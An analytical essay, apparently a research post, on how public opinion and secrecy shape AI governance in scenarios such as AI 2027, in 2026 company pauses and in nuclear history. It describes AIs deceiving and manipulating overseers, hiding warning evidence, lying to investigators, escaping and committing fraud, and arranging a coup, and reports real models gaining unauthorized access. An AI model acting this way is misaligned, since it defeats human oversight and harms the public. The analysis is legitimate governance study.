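Both results would make sense if companies stopped hiring beginners before they laid anyone off. They could also have other causes, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Most other economic statistics looked normal in mid-2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who expects AI to have enormous effects, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that America had low unemployment and decent growth. Workers' share of national income did reach a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter, according to Axios, but it had already been shrinking.

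If AI mainly harms people looking for their first job, the early programs in *AI 2027* would miss many of them. American unemployment insurance generally goes to people who have recently lost a job, so a graduate who never gets one receives nothing. A payment to "displaced workers" might also exclude someone who was never hired.

### Real proposals for a dividend

A dividend for everyone would reach that graduate, and several people in politics and the AI industry have proposed one, including Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a detailed version, *Moore's Law for Everything*, in 2021. Large companies would pay 2.5 percent of their value each year in shares, landowners would pay a 2.5 percent tax, and every adult would get about $13,500 a year within a decade.

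Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue could go to the government for redistribution. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 is $35 billion. A 3 percent tax on that would give each American about $3.

Such small sums explain why the dividend in *AI 2040* doesn't start until 2033. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Even if the government could collect that much in tax, it would raise only roughly $1,300 per person, about a twentieth of the dividend's starting level. AI has to become a much larger part of the economy before it can support everyone, and many people could lose their jobs in the meantime.

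A government can either tax AI companies and send citizens checks or give citizens shares in the companies. "Controlling the capital after AGI", a June 2026 essay by Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, classifies the main proposals. Congress could reduce or end the checks in the next budget, but confiscating shares that people already owned would be harder. Shares with voting rights would also give people some say in what the companies did.

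Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The payments have averaged less than $2,000 a year, too little to live on, but people defend them fiercely. In 1999, 83 percent of voters said no when the state asked whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it and repay what people had lost. The legislature refused to approve the back payments. Alaskans have voted mainly to protect the checks and have shown much less interest in slowing the oil production that funds them.

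## Who takes the decisions, and what keeps the public out?

Alaskans can defend their oil dividend because they all know about the oil, but few people in *AI 2027* know enough about the most advanced AI to do the same. In January 2027 of the scenario, only about 250 people, apart from Chinese spies, know everything that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-2, can do. Two hundred work for the company, including 140 who make the system more capable, 10 executives and only 10 who work on giving it the intended goals. The other 50 are officials: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the AI Safety Institute. None comes from Congress, the courts or a state government.

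At first, officials mostly listen. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because nobody else could stop the company in time. In February, the President's advisers from the technology industry oppose a proposal to nationalize OpenBrain, and he defers to them. In July, rival AI companies call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the President's support. Ordinary citizens lack these companies' money and lobbyists, so they have little chance of intervening in time.

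### The Oversight Committee

The government takes a formal share of control in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee. A contract needs no new law, and the Senate doesn't have to confirm the committee's members, so the public has no obvious chance to object beforehand.

In the slowdown ending, the committee grows a month later. The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this partly because they get a place in the combined project. The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, who may be the only elected member.

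The committee's greatest power is over the Spec, the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. The full committee must approve any change to it. In a Lawfare interview with Kevin Frazier, one of the scenario's authors said that the members end up in control because they choose the AIs' goals. The committee also decides who may use the best system.

Requiring every member's approval protects the members from one another, as does letting them read each other's conversations with the AIs. Outsiders can't read the conversations or propose changes to the Spec, so they have to hope that some members care about them. In March 2028, the committee discusses with its AI whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. The members mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing matters.

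The President makes some important decisions himself. He decides to try to overpower China after consulting the committee, and in the race ending he rejects China's offer of a pause at the urging of OpenBrain's leaders. By mid-2028 in that ending, officials still approve the largest decisions, but they almost always do what Agent-5 recommends.

### Keeping the public out

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts by withholding its best models. It presents this as the responsible choice because Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and survive if it escaped, but it really wants to concentrate on its own research. Real companies already withhold models. Kokotajlo estimated in April 2025 that companies typically announce a new ability three to nine months after achieving it.

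When research speeds up, the same delay hides much more progress. At the normal pace, a three-month delay hides three months of progress in algorithms. With the multiplier of 10 that OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, it hides two and a half years' worth, and with September's multiplier of 50, more than twelve years' worth. Foreign governments are uninformed too. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but the agreement covers only deployment outside the company, so OpenBrain can use a model for its own research for months without telling the British government.

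In May 2027, as employees go through security clearance, OpenBrain also sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathize with AI safety. It fears that the safety sympathizers might blow the whistle. The government later wiretaps employees to protect the company's secrets. Employers and governments could do all of this without AI, but automation means the company loses less by dismissing people, because it needs fewer of them.

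A smaller staff also makes secrets easier to keep. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any month. With 250 people, the chance of at least one leak in nine months is 1 − 0.999²²⁵⁰, or about 89 percent. With 25 people, it is about 20 percent. In the story, someone leaks the memo about Agent-4 five months after the dismissals, so the dismissals delay public knowledge but don't prevent it. The dismissals also remove some of the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

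Rivalry with China also keeps the public out, because it gives leaders a reason to ignore objections they have heard, as the White House does in August 2027. In September, OpenBrain's leaders worry that a pause would give away the lead, since China is only two months behind. In November of the race ending, the lead has grown to three months, and they ask why America should stop while it is winning. They treat both a narrow lead and a growing one as reasons to continue, so no change in the lead would persuade them to stop.

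This argument already works in Washington. In May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an order under which AI companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. The White House canceled the signing about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. Trump said that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. But the White House released a version of the order on June 2, less than two weeks later. Executives had also lobbied against the order, so it is hard to know whether their lobbying or concern about China influenced Trump more.

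Events in *AI 2027* also move too fast for institutions to keep up. The leak, the congressional subpoenas, the creation of the committee and its vote on Agent-4 all happen in October 2027. Even an efficient Congress would struggle to hold useful hearings before the vote. Events move this fast only if AI greatly speeds up AI research, but that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent. Agent-3 already makes research about ten times faster in June, when the best human researchers can still contribute.

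Speed is a weaker excuse by September 2028, when the Vice President tells voters that Congress would be too slow. It has become a reason for the committee to keep its power. The committee has existed for eleven months by then and the treaty with China has calmed things down, so Congress would have had time to decide who should control the AIs.

Finally, AI advisers shape what officials believe. In the race ending, Agent-5 can tell what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures the committee never sees any. Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours every day. Voters can still write to their senators, but Agent-5 may influence how the senators interpret those letters.

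Much of this would work without superintelligence, since the AI would only have to be as persuasive as an ordinary lobbyist. The much weaker Agent-3 already tells people what they want to hear. When OpenBrain's staff ask it about the AI race, it gives a calm answer that they find sensible. But a human lobbyist has opponents, and officials can ask an expert to check the lobbyist's figures. In April 2028 of the slowdown ending, AIs write most of the tests and most of the case for trusting Safer-4, which is far more capable than any human expert. Superintelligence strengthens this barrier more than the others, because misled officials might have no way of finding out.

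### The case against secret development

Kokotajlo argued against such secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, about two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide it because they fear a public backlash, competitors and anyone who might shut them down. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AIs were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

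He thinks even a company leader who wanted to seize power would tell the President about the project, because the White House might shut it down if it first heard about it from a whistleblower. A President who already knew about the project, and had agreed to protect it from China, would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The President would also lack the expertise to judge the AI's safety, and would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because each might leak. So involving one elected politician can make a project less accountable to everyone else.

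Kokotajlo expects one of two bad results. Most likely, the small group wrongly concludes that its AIs are safe. If the AIs are safe, the group has unprecedented power and may be tempted to use it. For example, its members might fear being put on trial for the risks they took and ask their AIs how to avoid it.

He used to think that openness was more dangerous than secrecy because announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that Chinese spies would discover what the American public didn't know. This reasoning is fairly convincing about China but less so about other American companies, which don't have an intelligence service and could learn a lot from an announcement. But OpenBrain's rivals in *AI 2027* respond to falling behind by asking for regulation, and they might have asked sooner if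 they had known how far behind they were.

His proposal falls between secrecy and releasing everything. Chief executives would promise not to build AGI in secret. Once a company's AIs passed certain tests, it would publish how well its best internal systems performed. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally, and explain to the public why it believed those models were safe. Employees could criticize that explanation online without asking permission. The trained models would stay secure so that terrorists couldn't copy them.

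Kokotajlo concedes that his proposal would let some dangerous people learn things sooner. He thinks this is worth it because 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the AIs. He also admits that the same small group would still make the decisions. The public would know what to object to, but it would need votes, lawsuits or some other leverage to make anyone listen.

In *AI 2040*, "total research transparency" means that the United States and China see all of each other's AI research, and so does the public. Companies must publish even their methods, which the 2025 essay would have let them keep secret.

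The paper describes less open versions. Companies could black out sensitive parts of their research, which would protect some secrets but leave the public dependent on whoever decided what to black out. They could keep their algorithms secret, but then outsiders couldn't properly discuss whether new systems were safe. Or governments could ban large-scale AI research, as they do for about six months of 2029 in the story, which would leave nothing new to publish.

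Full transparency means that anyone with enough chips can copy the best methods. The plan therefore relies on a deal between governments to control the chips, and publishing everything without one would be much riskier. However, the plan weakens most of the barriers that keep the public out in *AI 2027*. Companies have little left to hide, the deal with China removes the main excuse for racing, and slower progress gives legislatures time to act. Officials could still rely too heavily on AI advisers, although outsiders could examine how companies had trained them. AI Futures Project calls this the least bad plan it knows of, but the plan depends on two governments that currently prefer secrecy.

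### Decisions in 2026

Three decisions in late 2026 show how much of this already happens. OpenAI described the first in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Dario Amodei announced the second in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The third appears in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026).

| Decision | Who decided | What the public learned | What outsiders could do |
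|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. | OpenAI | In November, OpenAI gave the dates, the cause and its new controls. | Question the company or propose laws afterwards |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January. | Anthropic | On November 30, Amodei gave the length of the delay and the reasons for it. | Praise or criticize the delay, or sell Anthropic's shares |
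| Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography. | The two companies, which had informed the government | On December 5, they described the restrictions but kept the details of the weaknesses secret. | Ask them to do more, or search for the weaknesses independently |

OpenAI stopped in September because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It says frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under procedures it announced in August, automated monitors alert its own safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Fortune (2026) reported that those teams must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

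No legislature could react within an hour, so it makes sense for people inside the company to be able to stop a run. But outsiders could review the decision to restart it without making the emergency worse. Some members of Congress wanted more power over the companies and were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

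Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models, but not in response to an emergency. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before starting, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The run had been due to start in November, so the planned date had almost certainly passed when the public heard about the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful AI to projects such as alignment.

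Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project (December 2026) disagreed, estimating in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This may be partly because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues. Outsiders can publish such estimates, but Anthropic knows far more about its own research than they do.

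The same essay announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The pause could prevent harm, but it also resembles OpenBrain's decision about Agent-2, because the company can keep using models that the public can't. As an experiment, Anthropic will at least wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. *AI 2027* has no comparable waiting period.

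Amodei also wants governments to take over some of these decisions. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, and for independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He would also bar companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI also called for guardrails the same day. Until such rules exist, the public depends on what the companies choose to disclose.

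Employees may have had more influence than other people who don't take the decisions. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026). Some people in the industry thought that summer's training pauses were a direct result (Fortune, 2026). But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Because these leaders already said they wanted the same thing, the episode is weak evidence that employees can force them to slow down. Security failures also gave the companies reasons to pause. Anthropic, for example, stopped some training after Claude took unauthorized actions, and kept staff on security work until their teams met set criteria (Axios, 2026).

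The cryptography decision comes closest to the secrecy in *AI 2027*. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses and say they pose no immediate threat to the public. According to a *New York Times* report that Digg (December 2026) summarized in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement announced safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause. The agency apparently asked for a pause and did not get one, whereas in *AI 2027* OpenBrain treats the executive branch as the only body that could stop it.

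Secrecy is better justified here than in most of OpenBrain's decisions. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, because publishing it earlier would help attackers. But they normally publish the details afterwards, so other experts can check whether the danger was real and the repair worked. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. Until the companies release more, the public can't check their claim that there is no immediate threat.

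## Does public opinion ever change the outcome in these stories?

Leaders can keep the public out of a decision and still worry about how people will react to it. A reader can test whether that worry matters by changing only how the public feels and asking whether the decision would be different. In *AI 2027*, for example, the memo about Agent-4 could still leak and the safety researchers could still give their warnings, but newspaper readers might not care. If OpenBrain would still treat Agent-4 exactly as before, public opinion didn't change the outcome.

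Speeches and payments don't count as changes to the outcome. If the public had been happier, it would probably have received less job training in August 2027, but the White House would still have raced China.

Public pressure can also be enough to bring about a decision, or necessary for it to happen.

### Two votes that went 6–4

In AI 2027, the ten members of the Oversight Committee vote in October 2027 on whether to keep using Agent-4. They vote 6–4 to continue in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, because of "immense public pressure as well as their own fears of misalignment". Everything before the vote is the same in both endings, including the leak and the backlash, so public pressure isn't enough to stop Agent-4.

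It is harder to tell whether the pressure is necessary. Four of the ten members vote to slow down in the race ending and six in the slowdown ending, so two changed votes decide whether humanity survives or goes extinct. One changed vote would produce a tie, and the story gives no rule for breaking one. OpenBrain is already using Agent-4, so a tie would probably let it keep doing so.

| Members who vote to slow down only because of public pressure | Result if the public had been calm |
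|---|---|
| None | 6–4 to slow down |
| One | 5–5, so OpenBrain probably continues |
| Two or more | OpenBrain continues |

The pressure is therefore necessary to the outcome if it changes the votes of two members, or perhaps only one. *AI 2027* gives reasons for the committee as a whole but doesn't explain any individual member's vote, so readers can't tell how many votes the pressure changed.

Events in September suggest that public pressure was necessary. The safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to stop using Agent-4 before the public has heard of it. The leaders are interested but keep going, because the evidence is circumstantial and China is only two months behind. In October the evidence is still inconclusive and China is still two months behind, but the public is furious and government officials share in the decision. Those officials were nervous even before the leak, so they might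 have voted to slow down anyway. Still, it seems likely that at least one or two of the six who voted to slow down would not have done so without public pressure.

OpenBrain's employees also affect the vote, perhaps in the opposite direction, by helping the side that wants to race. Their protests, the only American ones in the story that clearly change a decision, stop the White House from replacing the CEO with someone it trusts. The CEO then pretends to be neutral and proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. The vote is close enough that a different CEO might have changed the result.

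After the vote in the race ending, OpenBrain publicly says it is adding safety measures, but it only makes a few quick fixes that hide the warning signs without solving the problem. These fixes give the public a response to its complaint, while Agent-4 continues designing its successor.

Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's leaders wait for proof after the vote before they shut Agent-4 down. The company first locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them telling contradictory lies. According to a footnote, this was enough evidence for the leaders and would have been "far more than enough evidence for most people". Public pressure helps give the researchers time to find it.

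### Talks and a treaty with China

In the race ending of AI 2027, most Americans support negotiating with China in November 2027, but the President refuses. He would also have refused if they had opposed negotiations, so public opinion makes no difference. Foreign governments don't change the outcome either. After the leak, European leaders hold summits with India, Israel, Russia and China to demand a pause, but OpenBrain continues.

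Leaders also ignore the public for much of the slowdown ending. In March 2028, most voters want AI to stop. But because China is close behind, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in April, although some people beg for more time. Public pressure may have helped win the vote the previous October, but it doesn't stop OpenBrain from building the superintelligence.

The treaty of July 2028 is a better example of public influence. Both governments agree to it partly because people want a deal. The governments are also uneasy about the pace of progress, and their AIs convince them that each side can check the other's compliance.

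Public opinion has no influence on the treaty's real terms, which America's Safer-4 and China's DeepCent-2 settle privately according to how powerful each side is. In the race ending, the two countries make a similar deal in 2029, and public opinion isn't among the reasons given. The AIs could probably have arranged a treaty without popular support, though perhaps not as early.

The public version of Safer-4, secretly instructed to improve the public mood, may also have increased support for the treaty, though *AI 2027* doesn't make this connection. If leaders help create the opinion they later follow, their following it is weaker evidence that the public influenced them.

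Voters could still affect the treaty in the November 2028 election. To enforce it, both countries are replacing their chips with ones that run a new AI, Consensus-1, which puts the treaty above any later orders. Once most chips run Consensus-1, a new president couldn't easily cancel the deal. In October the new chips are still a minority, so a president elected to stop the replacement might succeed, but the opposition candidate doesn't promise to stop it.

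The popular movement that appears to bring down China's government around 2030 gives the AIs a convenient opportunity for a coup. During secret bargaining in 2028, DeepCent-2 was already willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the government in return for a few percent more of outer space. If people in China had been content, the AIs would probably have found another way to do it.

### Fear of being found out

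The public can influence a decision without knowing about it. The committee has its AI help both major parties equally, partly out of idealism and partly because its members fear a whistleblower. They expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee chose the next president.

If nobody outside cared about fair elections, a whistleblower would be much less of a threat, and the opposition would have to rely on the members' idealism. So the public influences this decision, even though no voter hears the argument. The threat is believable because the members support different candidates and can read one another's conversations with the AI, so supporters of a rival candidate could see any cheating.

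Equal access makes the election fairer but doesn't slow AI down. It may not change who wins either, since the Vice President wins easily.

### Voters with more power

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project attributes the ten-year delay to "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments". In the Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, demand for a deal grows as alarming AI releases continue and people worry about their jobs. By then, according to SmarterX, power has concentrated in the president and a handful of technology executives. Voters therefore mostly have to influence the president.

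As in the 6–4 votes, public pressure isn't sufficient, since the same campaign can lead to any of the five plans. It might not be necessary either. The wise president Astral Codex Ten describes might have called Beijing without encouragement from voters, though a less wise one might have needed a great deal. Because the story guarantees good choices, it can't show how much pressure an ordinary president would need.

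Voters create the citizen's dividend, which matters a great deal to people with no other income, but the American and Chinese governments still decide how fast AI advances.

The public most clearly decides the outcome in "Imagine", by New Consensus. Millions of people have already lost their jobs, so nobody has to leak a secret to make voters angry. In the last month of the 2028 campaign, supporters give the eventual winner, Kate Park, a billion dollars. If voters had been less angry, one of the major parties would presumably have won. According to the story, the government could then have bailed out the failed banks, and the AI companies' computers and models could have gone to foreign competitors or to buyers at fire sales. Instead, President Park turns them into public institutions.

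Park's voters do face unusually weak opponents, since the companies are bankrupt and the parties have little to offer.

The public also changes a decision in *Diplomacy*, one of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. After an escaped model commits fraud, the President asks companies to pause new releases. The fraud is small, so the President probably would not have asked if the public had been calm. But the companies later resume work on more powerful AI.

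### Every case compared

In the table, opinion is decisive if a different public mood would have changed the decision. It is contributing if it was one of several causes and the decision might have been the same without it. Leaders override opinion when they go against what most people want. Opinion is cosmetic if it changes only leaders' statements or payments. The race and slowdown endings are from *AI 2027*.

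| Story | Decision or event | Role of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Both endings | The White House offers job training in August 2027. | Cosmetic |
| Both endings | The government creates the Oversight Committee. | Contributing, alongside officials' own fears |
| Both endings | The CEO stays in office. | Decisive, but only employees' opinion |
| Race ending | The committee keeps using Agent-4. | Overridden |
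| Race ending | OpenBrain announces safety measures. | Cosmetic |
| Race ending | The President rejects talks with China. | Overridden |
| Slowdown ending | The committee votes to slow down. | Contributing, probably decisive |
| Slowdown ending | Congress sends payments to displaced workers. | Cosmetic |
| Slowdown ending | OpenBrain builds superintelligence. | Overridden |
| Slowdown ending | Both parties get the same help from AI. | Contributing, through fear of a leak |
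| Slowdown ending | America and China sign a treaty. | Contributing to the signing but not the terms |
| Slowdown ending | The Vice President wins the election. | Decisive for who holds the office |
| Slowdown ending | The Chinese government falls. | Contributing at most |
| *AI 2040* | The President chooses Plan A. | Contributing, perhaps decisive |
| *AI 2040* | America creates the citizen's dividend. | Decisive for how people share the wealth |
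| "Imagine" | AI companies become public institutions. | Decisive for who owns them |
| *Diplomacy* | Companies pause new releases. | Probably decisive, but temporary |
| *Take-off*, "The cognitive revolution" | Humanity chooses slower progress in 2032. | Perhaps decisive, with AIs hosting the discussion |
| Boaz Barak's "hot mess" | Data center construction slows. | Contributing, with bad results |

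Public opinion is clearly decisive only for who runs a company or a country, who owns the AI companies, and how people share the wealth. It may be decisive for how fast AI develops in a few cases, but other causes are always present.

### When the public can tip a decision

Public opinion is most likely to change the outcome when leaders are almost evenly divided. Suppose a committee of ten needs six votes to slow down, and each member independently has a 40 percent chance of voting to do so. The chance of a slowdown is about 17 percent. If public anger raises each member's chance to 60 percent, the chance of a slowdown rises to about 63 percent. But if each member starts at 10 percent and the same anger raises this to 30 percent, the chance of a slowdown is still only about 5 percent. Real members would influence one another, so these numbers are only an illustration.

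The calculation helps explain why the public might succeed in October 2027 and fail a month later. The committee is split in October. In the race ending, it is "jubilant" in November about what Agent-5 can do, and the President agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that America should continue. By then people know enough to want talks with China, but few decision-makers side with them.

A leak matters most when people would otherwise not know what to object to. Nobody outside could have protested against Agent-4 without the whistleblower. In "Imagine" people can see the layoffs, and in *Diplomacy* a nonprofit and journalists help expose the escaped model. So an insider isn't always necessary. But in almost every case where the public has much effect, leaders are divided, frightened or already failing.

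Even then, the public usually has more influence on whether leaders act than on what they do. Angry people in the slowdown ending can't agree on a demand, so the committee and its AIs decide the details. Scott Alexander hopes to use this pattern with Plan A. On Astral Codex Ten, he cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape it. "Imagine" is a partial exception, because Park develops her program in hundreds of conversations with workers, mayors and others before she takes office.

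The writers' aims also affect whether the public gets its way. Leaders repeatedly override the public in the race ending of *AI 2027*, which its writers thought more likely. The public has more influence in the slowdown ending, which they wrote to keep humans in control, and in *AI 2040* and "Imagine", which both promote a program. Stories written to reach a better future are weak evidence that the public would have that influence in reality. In Barak's warning, by contrast, public anger helps cause a disaster.

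The public also has little time to act. In the race ending, December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. People first hear of Agent-4 in October, so they have less than three months to act on the news, and by the holidays most are celebrating the economic boom.

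## How has public opinion affected secret national-security technology programs?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about two months after the leak about Agent-4. The American government has previously built dangerous technology in secret, and several times the public found out while decisions about it still had to be made. The public's influence depended partly on how much it knew. During the Second World War, almost nobody outside the atomic bomb project knew enough to have an opinion about it. In 2013, anyone could read the court order that let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' phone records.

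### The atomic bomb

Secrecy about the atomic bomb began with physicists, who tried to censor their own research on nuclear fission. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb, soon replaced this self-censorship with formal secrecy, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. The army generally told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* puts the number of people who took part at about 130,000.

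Most members of Congress didn't know they were funding the atomic bomb. Officials first took money from other budgets, such as the Army Corps of Engineers'. By 1944 they feared that Germany was moving faster, so they asked congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight lawmakers knew what it was for, as the reporter Catie Edmondson explained in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. When House Speaker Sam Rayburn saw one of them talking to a journalist, he told the journalist that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the journalist didn't. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, grew suspicious, but the secretary of war asked him to trust the department. The secretary explained the project to him two years later, when Truman was president.

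Seven or eight lawmakers is still more than in *AI 2027*, where about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do and none of them is from Congress.

The Manhattan Project leaked more than its reputation suggests. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes one of the most serious. In March 1944, the *Cleveland Press* published an article by John Raper, who had just vacationed in New Mexico. He described a guarded city called Los Alamos, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director, and mentioned reports of tremendous explosions and a rumor about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until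 he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Wartime press censorship was voluntary, but officials stopped *Time* magazine from publishing a related story.

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the Manhattan Project was lucky that its enemies didn't work out from the leaks what it was doing. The leaks also gave ordinary readers nothing definite to object to, since they couldn't tell an atomic bomb from a ray gun. The whistleblower in *AI 2027* has a much bigger effect by leaking a memo that explains the danger.

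A better-informed public probably would not have stopped the bomb. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of its use on Japanese cities, but they answered as the war was ending in victory and before most had read much about radiation. Before Hiroshima, the clearest organized objections came from inside the project. About 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition to Truman in July 1945, but it probably never reached him.

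After the war, public opinion had more influence. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 opinion surveys with government decisions about arms control. He argues that public opinion was the key reason officials took up international control of atomic energy, over the objections of powerful parts of the government. In one survey, 55 percent of people supported international control. But most Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, and Graham says this reluctance also helped make the first American proposal almost impossible to negotiate.

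American scientists lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Their lobbying helped move control from the army to a civilian commission under the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed a year after Hiroshima. But people outside the government still knew very little about the weapons. Congress had kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

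### A secret on television

In September 1949 the United States detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The government then debated in secret whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which scientists expected to be far more powerful. In late October a committee of advisers led by Oppenheimer opposed a crash program. They weren't sure that anyone could build the weapon, and they warned that it could become a tool of genocide.

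The public learned of the H-bomb debate through a senator's blunder. On November 1, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado appeared on a television program about whether the country had too much atomic secrecy. Arguing for more secrecy, he gave an example of what scientists wanted to disclose, saying they were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. According to Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, few people noticed until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on November 18.

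Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had argued against it. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Truman told him they could have re-examined the question quietly if Senator Edwin Johnson had not talked about the bomb in public, but people were now so excited that the President had no real choice. Wellerstein concludes that Johnson's leak probably forced Truman's hand, because Congress and the public strongly favored the bomb.

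The diary is good evidence about the timing of the decision but weaker evidence that voters determined it, because Truman was talking to a colleague he was about to overrule, and public excitement made a convenient excuse. Congress was also pushing him, independently of Johnson's television appearance. A memorandum to Truman in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, warned that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was preparing to act soon. Some of its members had just returned from the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos wanting an immediate program. The National Security Council advisers Truman consulted also favored the bomb, and the Soviet test would have worried all of them even without Johnson's appearance.

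The public may have been less united than Truman thought. In a survey that Graham dates to just before the announcement, 49 percent wanted to try again for an agreement with Russia on the atomic bomb before trying to make a hydrogen bomb, so Truman could have tried talks first with about half the country behind him. After the announcement, 69 percent wanted to seek an agreement covering both weapons. Graham treats the difference as a dramatic change of attitude, but the second question did not ask about delaying the hydrogen bomb, so some of the 69 percent would probably have said yes before the announcement too.

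Truman also limited further debate with a secret order, accompanying his announcement, that barred officials from releasing any more information about the hydrogen bomb without his approval. About ten weeks of public debate had made it harder for him to hold back. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the October 2027 leak strengthens the people who want to slow down. Americans learn from it that their own side's AI may be out of control, whereas in 1949 they had just learned that their rival had caught up.

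### Fallout

Nuclear tests were harder to hide than laboratories. On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and a crew member later died. India's prime minister called for an end to testing, the pope warned about fallout, and the White House received a lot of mail.

Most Americans nevertheless supported the tests. Graham found that in April 1954, weeks after the accident, 71 percent wanted hydrogen bomb tests to go ahead. The share of Americans with fairly detailed knowledge of fallout rose from 17 percent in 1955 to 56 percent in 1961, and by 1957 a slim majority thought it was dangerous. Yet surveys between 1946 and 1963 found, on average, 60 percent in favor of continued testing and 28 percent against.

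These answers look contradictory because pollsters asked about two different policies. People mostly opposed stopping American tests while the Soviet Union could continue, but they solidly supported an agreement binding both countries.

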